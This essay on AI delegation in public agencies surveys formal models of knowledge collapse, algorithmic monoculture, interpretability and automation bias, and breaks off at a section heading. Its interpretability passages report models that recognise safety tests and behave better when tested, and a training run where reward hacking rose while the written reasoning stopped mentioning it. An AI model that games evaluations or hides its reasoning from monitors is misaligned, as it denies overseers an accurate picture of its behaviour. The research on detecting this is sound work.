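The double standard also matters much less to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than to Danaher's, because they never claim that human institutions are transparent. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd protects people even if he can't explain himself, and a tax office's dependence on citizens' earnings protects them too. People lose these protections when machines take over the work, even if the humans who did it before were also hard to understand. If Zerilli and colleagues are right, legitimacy requires less transparency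 from AI than Danaher thought, but the prediction that people will lose influence is largely unaffected.

### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, makes a different objection to Danaher's argument. Opacity can make a government illegitimate, he argues, but only because it leads to violations of obligations to the public and of the public's rights. A minister who conceals the reasons for a policy does wrong because ministers owe the public an account. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, at least not in the relevant sense. The standards that philosophers developed for human rulers therefore apply less strongly to algorithmic ones, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs another basis for that view.

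The first half of this argument seems right and useful. If opacity matters because it damages people's rights, then a readable formula with no right of appeal could be worse than an opaque model with a generous right of appeal. This also suggests that researchers assessing an agency's legitimacy should focus more on whether claimants receive reasons and corrections than on whether engineers can interpret the network.

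An agency that adopts a model's score still has obligations to the cannery worker, and it cannot escape them by buying software. That the model itself owes the worker nothing is therefore less of a problem for most delegation than it first appears. Courts have agreed. In a case that *The contractual vacuum* (2026) discusses, the District Court of The Hague held the Dutch state responsible for a welfare fraud detection system that breached the right to private life because it was not transparent and foreseeable enough.

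Volkov's puzzle becomes harder as institutions delegate more. *The contractual vacuum* describes how outsourcing can leave a public body formally responsible for a decision while its suppliers hold the facts it would need to justify that decision. The agency still owes the claimant a reason, but nobody who works there can give her one. A court can order the agency to stop using the system, and the agency can comply if it still has caseworkers who can assess a claim.

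## Formal models of delegation and shared knowledge

The case for gradual disempowerment depends on quantities that verbal arguments leave vague, such as how much less effort people make when a machine helps them, or how much of a complex system an auditor can see. A few economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models that make these quantities explicit. The models can show which conditions would have to hold for delegation to do lasting harm, and therefore what researchers would need to measure, but they can't predict what will happen to a real agency or court.

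### Why good advice can shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. The paper assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, since a doctor who knows the symptoms but not the disease can't treat the patient. The AI in the main model gives advice only about the individual case.

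In each period a new group of people tries to estimate two unknown numbers, one that everybody shares and one that is personal. An estimate succeeds if it is off by less than 1. In slightly simplified notation, a person's expected payoff is

U = b·P(X) + c·P(X)·P(Y) − eᵅ/α

- X is the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of the person's knowledge of their own case. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so higher is better.
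- P gives the chance that an estimate succeeds. It is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4.
- b is the gain from getting only the general part right, and c the extra gain from getting both right.
- e is the person's effort and eᵅ/α its cost. Because α is greater than 1, each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

Knowledge of one's own case comes from three places, so Y = s + λe + A. Here s is what the person knows at the outset, λ is how much each unit of effort adds, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. People work harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

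c·P(X)·λ·p(Y) = eᵅ⁻¹

The left side is the benefit of extra effort, and p(Y) is the slope of P, or how much a little more precision improves the chance of success. This slope falls quickly as precision rises. If advice raises Y from 1 to 4, the benefit of further effort falls by almost 90%, so people sensibly put in less effort. More general knowledge has the opposite effect, because a higher P(X) increases the benefit of studying one's own case.

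The trouble is that the same effort also maintains general knowledge, which changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + μNe) + Σ²

X is general knowledge in this period and X′ is general knowledge in the next. N is the number of people who share what they learn, and μ is how much each unit of effort, e, adds to the common stock. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less useful. If Σ² is 0.25 and X is 2, X falls to 1.33 in one period when nobody makes an effort. To keep it at 2, the community has to contribute 2 new units (μNe = 2).

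Each person adds only a tiny amount to shared knowledge, so nobody takes that contribution into account when choosing how hard to work. This makes effort a public good. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but posting an explanation on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, mainly helps strangers. People would therefore contribute too little even without AI, and accurate personal advice from AI makes them contribute even less.

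### When the high-knowledge state disappears

Whether this leads to a modest decline or a collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort. In the model, this is the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its benefit falls by 1% and has a critical value of 4.

The threshold of ε = 4 comes from the case where general knowledge is nearly gone. Keeping a small stock X from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². The benefit of effort is then roughly proportional to √X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, this exponent is above 2, so as X falls, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed to maintain the stock, and a small stock shrinks to nothing. If ε is below 4, a small stock grows back.

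When ε is below 4, better AI lowers the long-run level of general knowledge but creates no trap. When ε is above 4 and the AI's advice isn't too accurate, a community stays well informed if its stock of general knowledge starts above a tipping point, and loses that knowledge if it starts below. As the AI improves, the level of knowledge in the well-informed state falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the well-informed state no longer exists, and the community loses its general knowledge however much it started with. Just below that accuracy, improving the AI even reduces what people know about their own cases, because they lose more knowledge by making less effort than they gain from the better advice.

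The most important objection in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) is that nobody has measured ε. A value of 4 means that people cut their effort by about a third when its benefit falls by 10%. That seems high for doctors or lawyers, whose licences and liability oblige them to keep learning, but less so for people without such obligations. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company documents.

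The people in the model know exactly how accurate their AI is and use its advice optimally. Knowledge still collapses, so opacity isn't needed for this result. The model has no managers, courts or training rules. A real agency has all of these and can tell its staff to learn things they wouldn't choose to learn for their own benefit.

### An illustrative benefits office

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let K be the knowledge of an agency's staff, from 0 to 1, and h the share of claims they decide by hand. Each year the office loses a fifth of its knowledge as people leave and circumstances change, and only claims decided by hand renew it:

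K′ = 0.8K + 0.2h

Kallel and El Louadi use an equation of this form as a simplified version of the main model. Managers leave more claims to staff when the staff are good at handling them, and fewer when the AI is good. Suppose managers choose h = mK²/(K² + 0.16), where m falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

| m | Staff knowledge can settle at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
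| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Below 0.80 | 0 | None |

The first improvements cost the office some of its knowledge. A further small improvement, from 0.82 to just below 0.80, eventually costs it everything.

Suppose an office with K = 0.80 buys a much better system, so that m drops from 1 to 0.6. Staff knowledge falls to 0.56 after five years, 0.42 after ten and 0.24 after twenty. If the office goes back to its old system in year 20, staff knowledge slowly recovers. By year 23, K is 0.19, just below the tipping point under the old system, and going back no longer helps. Nothing dramatic happens that year, and a manager looking at the accuracy of decisions might see no reason for concern.

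The agency could still recover by requiring staff to decide every claim by hand, which would bring K back to 0.67 in four years. Meanwhile, claimants would depend on staff who knew very little, and the example optimistically assumes that beginners learn as much from a claim as experts do. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people who choose for themselves whether to use AI. It finds that a population relying on AI returns to independent work only if a lone person who stops using it regains enough skill before switching back to AI. That depends on how quickly people relearn a skill rather than how quickly they lose it. An agency deciding whether it can safely delegate should therefore find out how long it takes to train a caseworker from scratch.

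Offices keep experienced staff partly as a backup for when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm in this position and shows that the backup is hard to maintain because a more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practise it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that output rises at first with AI help but can end up lower if the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain. Deskilling among experienced endoscopists who routinely used AI suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

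### Knowledge that doesn't depend on everyone's effort

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people, particularly experienced specialists who mainly pass on knowledge and don't stop when a machine gives novices good advice. The people in the model are identical and live for one period, with no overlap between generations. If even a few such specialists kept contributing, zero knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

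Robbins is right about the mathematics, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove nearly the same result in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge through "synthetic data", as systems already do in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the result. General knowledge in the low state then stays above zero. But more accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge, and a stock slightly above zero may be of little practical use.

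In the benefits office, the long-run level of knowledge depends heavily on how much teaching adds. With m at 0.6, knowledge eventually falls to zero without teaching. If a few senior caseworkers add 0.02 a year by teaching, a tenth of what a full caseload would add, knowledge settles at 0.40. If they add only 0.01, it settles at about 0.07. Halving a small teaching staff might therefore remove most of its benefit. Robbins's objection shows that knowledge need not vanish, but older staff will protect an agency only temporarily if it stops hiring juniors.

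In another extension, AI pools what people learn as well as advising them. Better pooling alone always helps in the model, because more people then learn from each person's effort. Acemoglu and colleagues let the size of the sharing community grow exponentially with the AI's accuracy, at a rate η. If η is below 1/(2(α − 1)), general knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy increases without limit, because effort also shrinks exponentially. With α = 1.2, this threshold is 2.5. The proof doesn't apply above the threshold, and nobody knows the real value of η.

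Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that AI could contribute more as it gets more accurate, which might raise general knowledge. They cite the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. The synthetic-data extension doesn't cover this possibility, because it holds the AI's contribution fixed. Kallel and El Louadi's argument is strong in biology and mathematics, where people can test a result, but weaker in a benefits office, where no experiment or proof checker can establish that a refusal was right.

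People can also stop relying on advice when it fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which people copy an AI's answer and, if they find that it fails, learn the answer themselves. This overcomes an old paradox in which easy copying leaves a population no better off on average. But people have to notice the failure, and if the cannery worker doesn't appeal, her caseworker never finds out that the AI model was wrong.

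### Should a government make AI less accurate?

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a community's long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a single peak and then falls. Where collapse is possible, the peak comes before the point of collapse. In very large communities, the best precision is 1/α of the precision at which collapse occurs, or about 83% of it if α is 1.2.

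The regulator in this model can only make the advice less accurate, by adding random noise. The best policy has two phases. First, the regulator suppresses the advice entirely, so that people must work things out for themselves and rebuild their general knowledge. Once their knowledge is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level. A community that starts with plenty of knowledge can skip the first phase. The policy can't rescue a community whose knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point that applies without AI.

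The result depends on the assumption that policies are ranked by average welfare over an infinite future. Under that assumption, the losses from a temporary ban don't count, whether it lasts five years or fifty. They would matter to the cannery worker if a deliberately blurred score made her lose this winter's benefit. An elected government would have to give present claimants some weight, and the best policy would then probably be milder.

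Kallel and El Louadi think a general cap on accuracy is politically infeasible because no developer wants to make its own product less accurate, and governments would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it, although individual professions might manage. Fetzer adds in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that financial markets already reward private predictions far more than checking and sharing knowledge, so firms would stand to lose money from a cap.

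Both commentaries favor strengthening the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as universities and public repositories. The model supports this because better sharing raises welfare at any level of AI accuracy, but the returns diminish quickly. For large communities, the precision of advice they can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of their size, so growing from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles the tolerable precision.

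### What a regulator can do with a partial view

A regulator may need to control a system it can't fully understand. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a lender that builds a complex credit score and a regulator that wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. The regulator can't take in the whole score, so it sees only a simple summary of how the score varies on average with a few chosen facts about applicants. It can dictate what that summary must look like, but the lender is free to choose the rest.

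The obvious alternative is to ban complex scores and require a formula simple enough to read in full. Let f be the lender's ideal score for each applicant and r the regulator's. Allowing complex scores and checking their summaries works better for the regulator when

error(f − r) < error(r)

where "error" is the average squared error that remains after fitting the best simple formula. In words, the disagreement between the two must be easier to summarise than a good score is. Suppose predicting repayment well takes hundreds of details, but the lender and regulator disagree only about how to treat home-equity loans. A simple formula would throw away most of those details to settle one dispute. If the disagreement runs through hundreds of details and a five-factor formula predicts almost as well, the regulator should insist on the formula.

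The regulator also has to choose what to look at. Many explanation tools report the facts that account for most of a model's behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator does better with the facts that best reveal the disagreement. In their example, a company wants to avoid disadvantaging women in hiring. A general summary might concentrate on college degrees because these affect the scores most. But if the disagreement is about gaps in applicants' CVs, which differ between men and women, the company should examine how the model treats gaps.

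They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables and limited the regulator to five. The table shows how much more often each score approved majority applicants than minority applicants.

| Type of score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no checks | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
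| Complex, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.103 |

The targeted check removed the gap and predicted repayment better than the simple formula did. In a second test, where the regulator worried about defaults in a recession, the targeted summary was only slightly better than the general one, because both picked out similar signs of risky borrowing.

The result weakens the claim that people must fully understand a system to steer it. A minister who suspects that the benefits model treats seasonal workers badly could check the facts that identify seasonal work and demand a change, without reading the rest of the network. This summary comes from the model's outputs, so the minister doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself.

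However, the theory assumes that the regulator knows where it disagrees with the lender, has the same information about applicants as the lender, and can enforce its demands. A targeted check can miss harm that nobody thought to look for. The model also leaves out the claimant. A targeted audit might make her treatment fairer on average without giving her a reason for her score of 0.54.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

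Each of these models treats accuracy as a property of one system, but organisations that use the same system also share its mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a shared algorithm, which is somewhat more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

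Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though together they would hire better people if both used the less accurate humans. If the firm that hires second uses the same list as its rival, it gets whoever the list ranks second. An independent evaluator assesses the candidates afresh and may spot someone the list underrated. Each firm still prefers the algorithm because it ignores the harm its choice does to the other.

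The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates it is about 4%, and in another with three firms the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing makes no difference for some patterns of error and helps for others. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total. They find this reassuring, but it still allows a large loss. The guarantee also requires that each source of advice be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the sources are systematically biased, the loss can grow without limit.

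Shared systems can distort what people learn as well as whom they hire. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, while an AI trains on these opinions and feeds a summary back. If one global AI updates too quickly, it mostly repeats views it helped to form, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's beliefs. Separate AI systems for particular communities or topics do improve them. The model puts the global system at a disadvantage by assuming that nobody gathers new evidence after the start. A benefits agency gets new claims every day, but if an AI decides most of them, the records of those decisions provide little independent evidence.

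The hiring result doesn't apply directly to benefits agencies, because they don't compete for claimants, but they still risk repeating mistakes, especially on appeal. Suppose a caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, and a second caseworker, whose mistakes are unrelated, reviews every refusal with the same error rate. Only 1% of valid claims are then refused twice. If the agency instead uses one model with that error rate for both stages, and the file hasn't changed, the second decision will repeat the first and the full 10% will be refused twice.

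## Laboratory tests of whether a model's reasons can be read

The case against opaque delegation assumes that nobody can find out why a trained model reached a decision. Researchers have made enough progress that this assumption needs checking. They have tried reading models' internal computations, reading the reasoning that some models write before answering, and asking models to explain their decisions. Most of this work is on language models, so suppose the cannery worker's agency replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads her file, writes some reasoning, refuses the claim and drafts the letter.

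### Turning a model's internal numbers into text

When a language model processes a file, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate these numbers into English. It uses two extra copies of the model:

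1. Researchers record an activation from a middle or late layer of the model they want to study.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the numbers and writes a short description.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the recovered numbers come closer to the originals.

The quality of the translation is

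1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means the reconstructor recovered the numbers perfectly. The systems in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructor failed to recover between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the numbers.

A description can score well and still be false. If the verbalizer always wrote "retired teacher" when the file was about a cannery worker, the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase back into the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this less likely by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, but the descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to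 be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. In the benefits case, a description might correctly refer to a short work history but get the number of weeks wrong, and the refusal depends on that number.

The researchers edited one description to test whether the descriptions have anything to do with what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into numbers. They then added the difference to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about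 half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The description had therefore captured some, but not all, of what influenced the output.

The method also helped find the cause of a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that, well before producing a foreign word, the model was treating the writer as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. An outside expert could check those examples without trusting the verbalizer.

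### What the tools still miss

Regulators often rely on a supplier's test results, and reading a model's internal activations can show when those results are misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on a set of safety tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, and when researchers weakened the part of its activations associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic, using the newer translation method, found unspoken signs that a model had recognised a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. An agency that tests a model on sample claims before buying it could get misleading results for the same reason.

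Other tools produce more readings than anyone can use. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation down into a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a claim file has 2,000 tokens and 50 features are active at each, an investigator has 100,000 readings to check. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the activations over a whole message first, which would cut that to 50. In one example, where the assistant got a number puzzle wrong, the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest token-by-token features were about digits and arithmetic. But averaging loses detail, which in the cannery worker's case could include the three missing weeks. A judge (itself an AI model) picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the token-by-token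 ones.

Some researchers think networks may be easier to read than this suggests. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined the open model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of its neurons, the network's individual units, seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds up, researchers could often study neurons directly instead of training another system to untangle them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques would work on those companies' unpublished designs. A list of what each neuron does would also not explain a refusal, because a refusal depends on how thousands of neurons combine.

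The leading teams have lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. A government shouldn't plan on having a full account soon, though neither change proves that one is impossible.

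An official could reasonably use internal readings to decide where to look, and a court could rely on what the official found there, such as a faulty batch of training data. A translated activation alone would be poor evidence of why the agency refused a claim. The tools are also changing quickly, so an expert report could be out of date by the time of an appeal. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers by removing noisy data that had corrupted the earlier version. An agency that rents its model over the internet could not take these readings itself, because it receives only text and the supplier has the activations.

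### Reading what a model writes before it answers

The agency does have text to read, because many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the written steps can help it reach the answer, much as paper helps a person do long division. The model can also do some of the computation inside its layers without writing it out.

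Researchers test for such gaps by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a different option from the one it chose, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

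Those models are old, and the questions may have made the results look worse than they would on other tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without any working, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing it down. Having to write out the steps makes its reasoning easier to monitor, but that protection is weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

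A tribunal could run the same test on a benefit claim. Suppose the cannery worker's file contains a note from a former caseworker reading "possible fraud, no evidence". Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the tribunal could have the agency process the file 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the model refuses the claim 90 times with the note and 40 times without it, the note is affecting its decisions, whatever its written reasoning contains.

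Silence in the reasoning is much weaker evidence than a mention. Suppose 10% of refusals depend on an improper note, and the model mentions the note in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. A reviewer who reads the reasoning and finds no mention can lower the chance that the note decided the case only from 10% to 7.7%:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

If the reasoning does mention the note, the claimant has evidence close to an admission. Courts could therefore admit written reasoning more readily as evidence against an agency than in its favour.

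### How training can hide a shortcut

Companies can accidentally make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers.

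According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for language about hacking would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

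Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the written reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is one small run with one comparison, and the figures for other models could be quite different. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning remained useful. Worryingly, the reasoning came to contain fewer bad statements, the usual sign of success, while the behaviour was getting worse.

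A benefits agency might do the same thing with good intentions. If reviewers kept finding remarks about claimants' neighbourhoods in the reasoning, managers could ask the supplier to train them out. The remarks might disappear while the neighbourhood still affected decisions. To detect this, the agency would have to compare decisions on files that differ only in the address.

Some models can also change what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. An agency therefore can't assume that the text is an unedited record, although the ability to control reasoning doesn't prove that a model uses it to conceal anything. A supplier's assurance is also only as reliable as the tests available at the time.

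### Asking the model to explain itself

The simplest way to get an explanation from a model is to ask for one after the decision. The explanation may read well without describing how the model decided, but researchers can test it by checking whether it predicts the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also say that penguins can. If it says that penguins can't, the explanation was wrong about how the model decides, even though the first answer was right. Yanda Chen, then at Columbia University, and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). People read an explanation and used it to infer how the model would answer related questions, and they were often wrong. Explanations that people found more plausible did not predict the model's answers any better, which is a bad sign for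 any review in which an official judges an explanation by whether it sounds reasonable.

Models also have trouble describing where their own decisions would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models to alter a case so that the models would decide it differently. Without further instructions, the models usually changed the case enough to reverse the decision, but much more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they tended to change too little. A claimant who asked how much work she needed to qualify could thus be told to find far more than necessary, or so little that the agency would refuse her again.

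Later results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models on about 7,000 altered cases from health, business and ethics. Observers who had read a model's explanation predicted its decisions better than those who had not, closing 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by a different model, even a stronger one, so models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. At a rate of 10%, an agency that sent 50,000 refusals a year would give 5,000 people a seriously wrong account of how it had decided.

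The agency can test a stated reason before it sends the letter. If the reason is that 24 weeks fall short of the required 26, an officer can change 24 to 27, adjust the payslips to match, and run the file again several dozen times. Approvals should then become much more common. If they rise only from 4% to 9%, the letter is wrong about what decided the case. The officer should also change facts that are supposed to be irrelevant, such as the claimant's address, because a true reason can still leave out something that mattered as much.

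This kind of test is probably the most useful evidence a court could ask for. It requires neither access to activations nor trust in the model's account of itself. The agency must keep the exact version of the model it used, though, since a supplier's update could change the results. The test also covers only the facts that somebody thought to vary. Müller argues that the point of explainable AI, at least for now, is to let people explain the decisions they based on a system, without expecting the system to explain its own reasoning. An officer who has run the test can explain the decision to refuse the cannery worker.

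### Explaining an agency instead of a decision

A correct explanation of every decision may still not explain what an agency is doing. Suppose one model flags benefit claims for a manual check when the employment record is complicated, as it often is for seasonal workers. Under a written rule, the agency cancels any flagged claim not checked within 30 days. Each month, a second model assigns the checking team enough staff time to process as many claims as the team approved the month before.

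In this invented agency, 400 claims are flagged each month, and the team has time to check 300 in the first month. It approves 90% of those, or 270, and the 100 it doesn't check lapse. The next month it has time to check only 270, so 130 lapse. By the twelfth month it can check 94, and 306 lapse. If the lapsed claims are as likely to be valid as the checked ones, the agency is turning away about 275 people entitled to benefits that month.

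Anyone who asked could get a true answer about any part of this process. The first model flagged the cannery worker's claim because she had two employers. The rule cancelled it because 30 days had passed. The second model cut the team's hours because approvals had fallen. Neither model had changed, the staff worked as well as before, and no one had amended the rule. Lapsed claims tripled because they reduced approvals, fewer approvals reduced the time for checking claims, and more claims then lapsed. Even a perfect reading of both models' activations would not reveal this loop unless someone also compared the staffing records with the lapsed claims over several months.

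Müller cites a definition under which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. This fits the example well, since the supplier, the personnel office and the legal department may each have access to a different step. Better interpretability would help each of them with their own part, but surveying the whole requires shared records, someone with the authority to see them all, and enough time to work out how the parts affect one another.

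The experiments on activations, hints and self-explanations examined one model at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether people can explain an institution of many models, employees and rules. Sociologists have studied that problem in organisations without AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems with little slack, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresees. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traced the loss of an American space shuttle to years in which engineers and managers came to accept damage to the rocket's seals as normal, mostly while following the rules.

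Vaughan could work from memos and interviews with people who remembered why they had accepted the damage. An investigator of a largely automated agency would have far more complete logs and could simulate the whole staffing loop with one rule removed. But if the employees who used to assess claims had left, there might be nobody to ask why the 30-day rule had once seemed harmless, and a model's answer to that question would need testing.

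## Experiments on people who supervise or rely on AI

An agency that has a caseworker supervise an AI model assumes that she will notice when the model is wrong and that she could still assess a claim without it. Researchers have tested both assumptions on doctors, civil servants, law students and programmers. The results depend a good deal on how hard the AI's output is to check and on whether people use the AI to learn or to avoid the work.

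### Do reviewers notice a wrong recommendation?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she approves the model's mistaken refusal. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't look for the cannery worker's three missing weeks because the model didn't flag them.

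In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so radiologists may be misled less often in a clinic.

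Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They recruited civil servants for the last one. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in any of the experiments, so the researchers reported no automation bias.

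That finding is limited because people may follow both algorithms and experts too readily. A caseworker who would approve a colleague's mistaken refusal as easily as a model's has no particular bias toward machines, but the claimant still goes without her money. The mammography experiment is more relevant to agencies because it compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones.

The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show it. They took part soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect it had made them more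 alert. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. Decisions about fictional teachers also may not reveal much about how officials treat real ones.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted its recommendations more when these matched their own professional judgement. If caseworkers behave the same way, they will catch the model's errors only when they disagree with it. They may share quite a few of its errors, since the benefits model learned from their office's past decisions.

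Judges seem less easily swayed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on decision aids in the courts, describes the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool, which covered 1,891 cases and found no effect on the main outcomes. The review also cites evidence that automated recommendations lose influence over time. These findings should ease fears of blind deference, but they don't show that judges catch errors, because a judge who ignores a tool ignores its good advice as well as its bad. A complete draft ruling from a language model may also be harder to set aside than the score or short recommendation these tools produce.

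### A trial with court files

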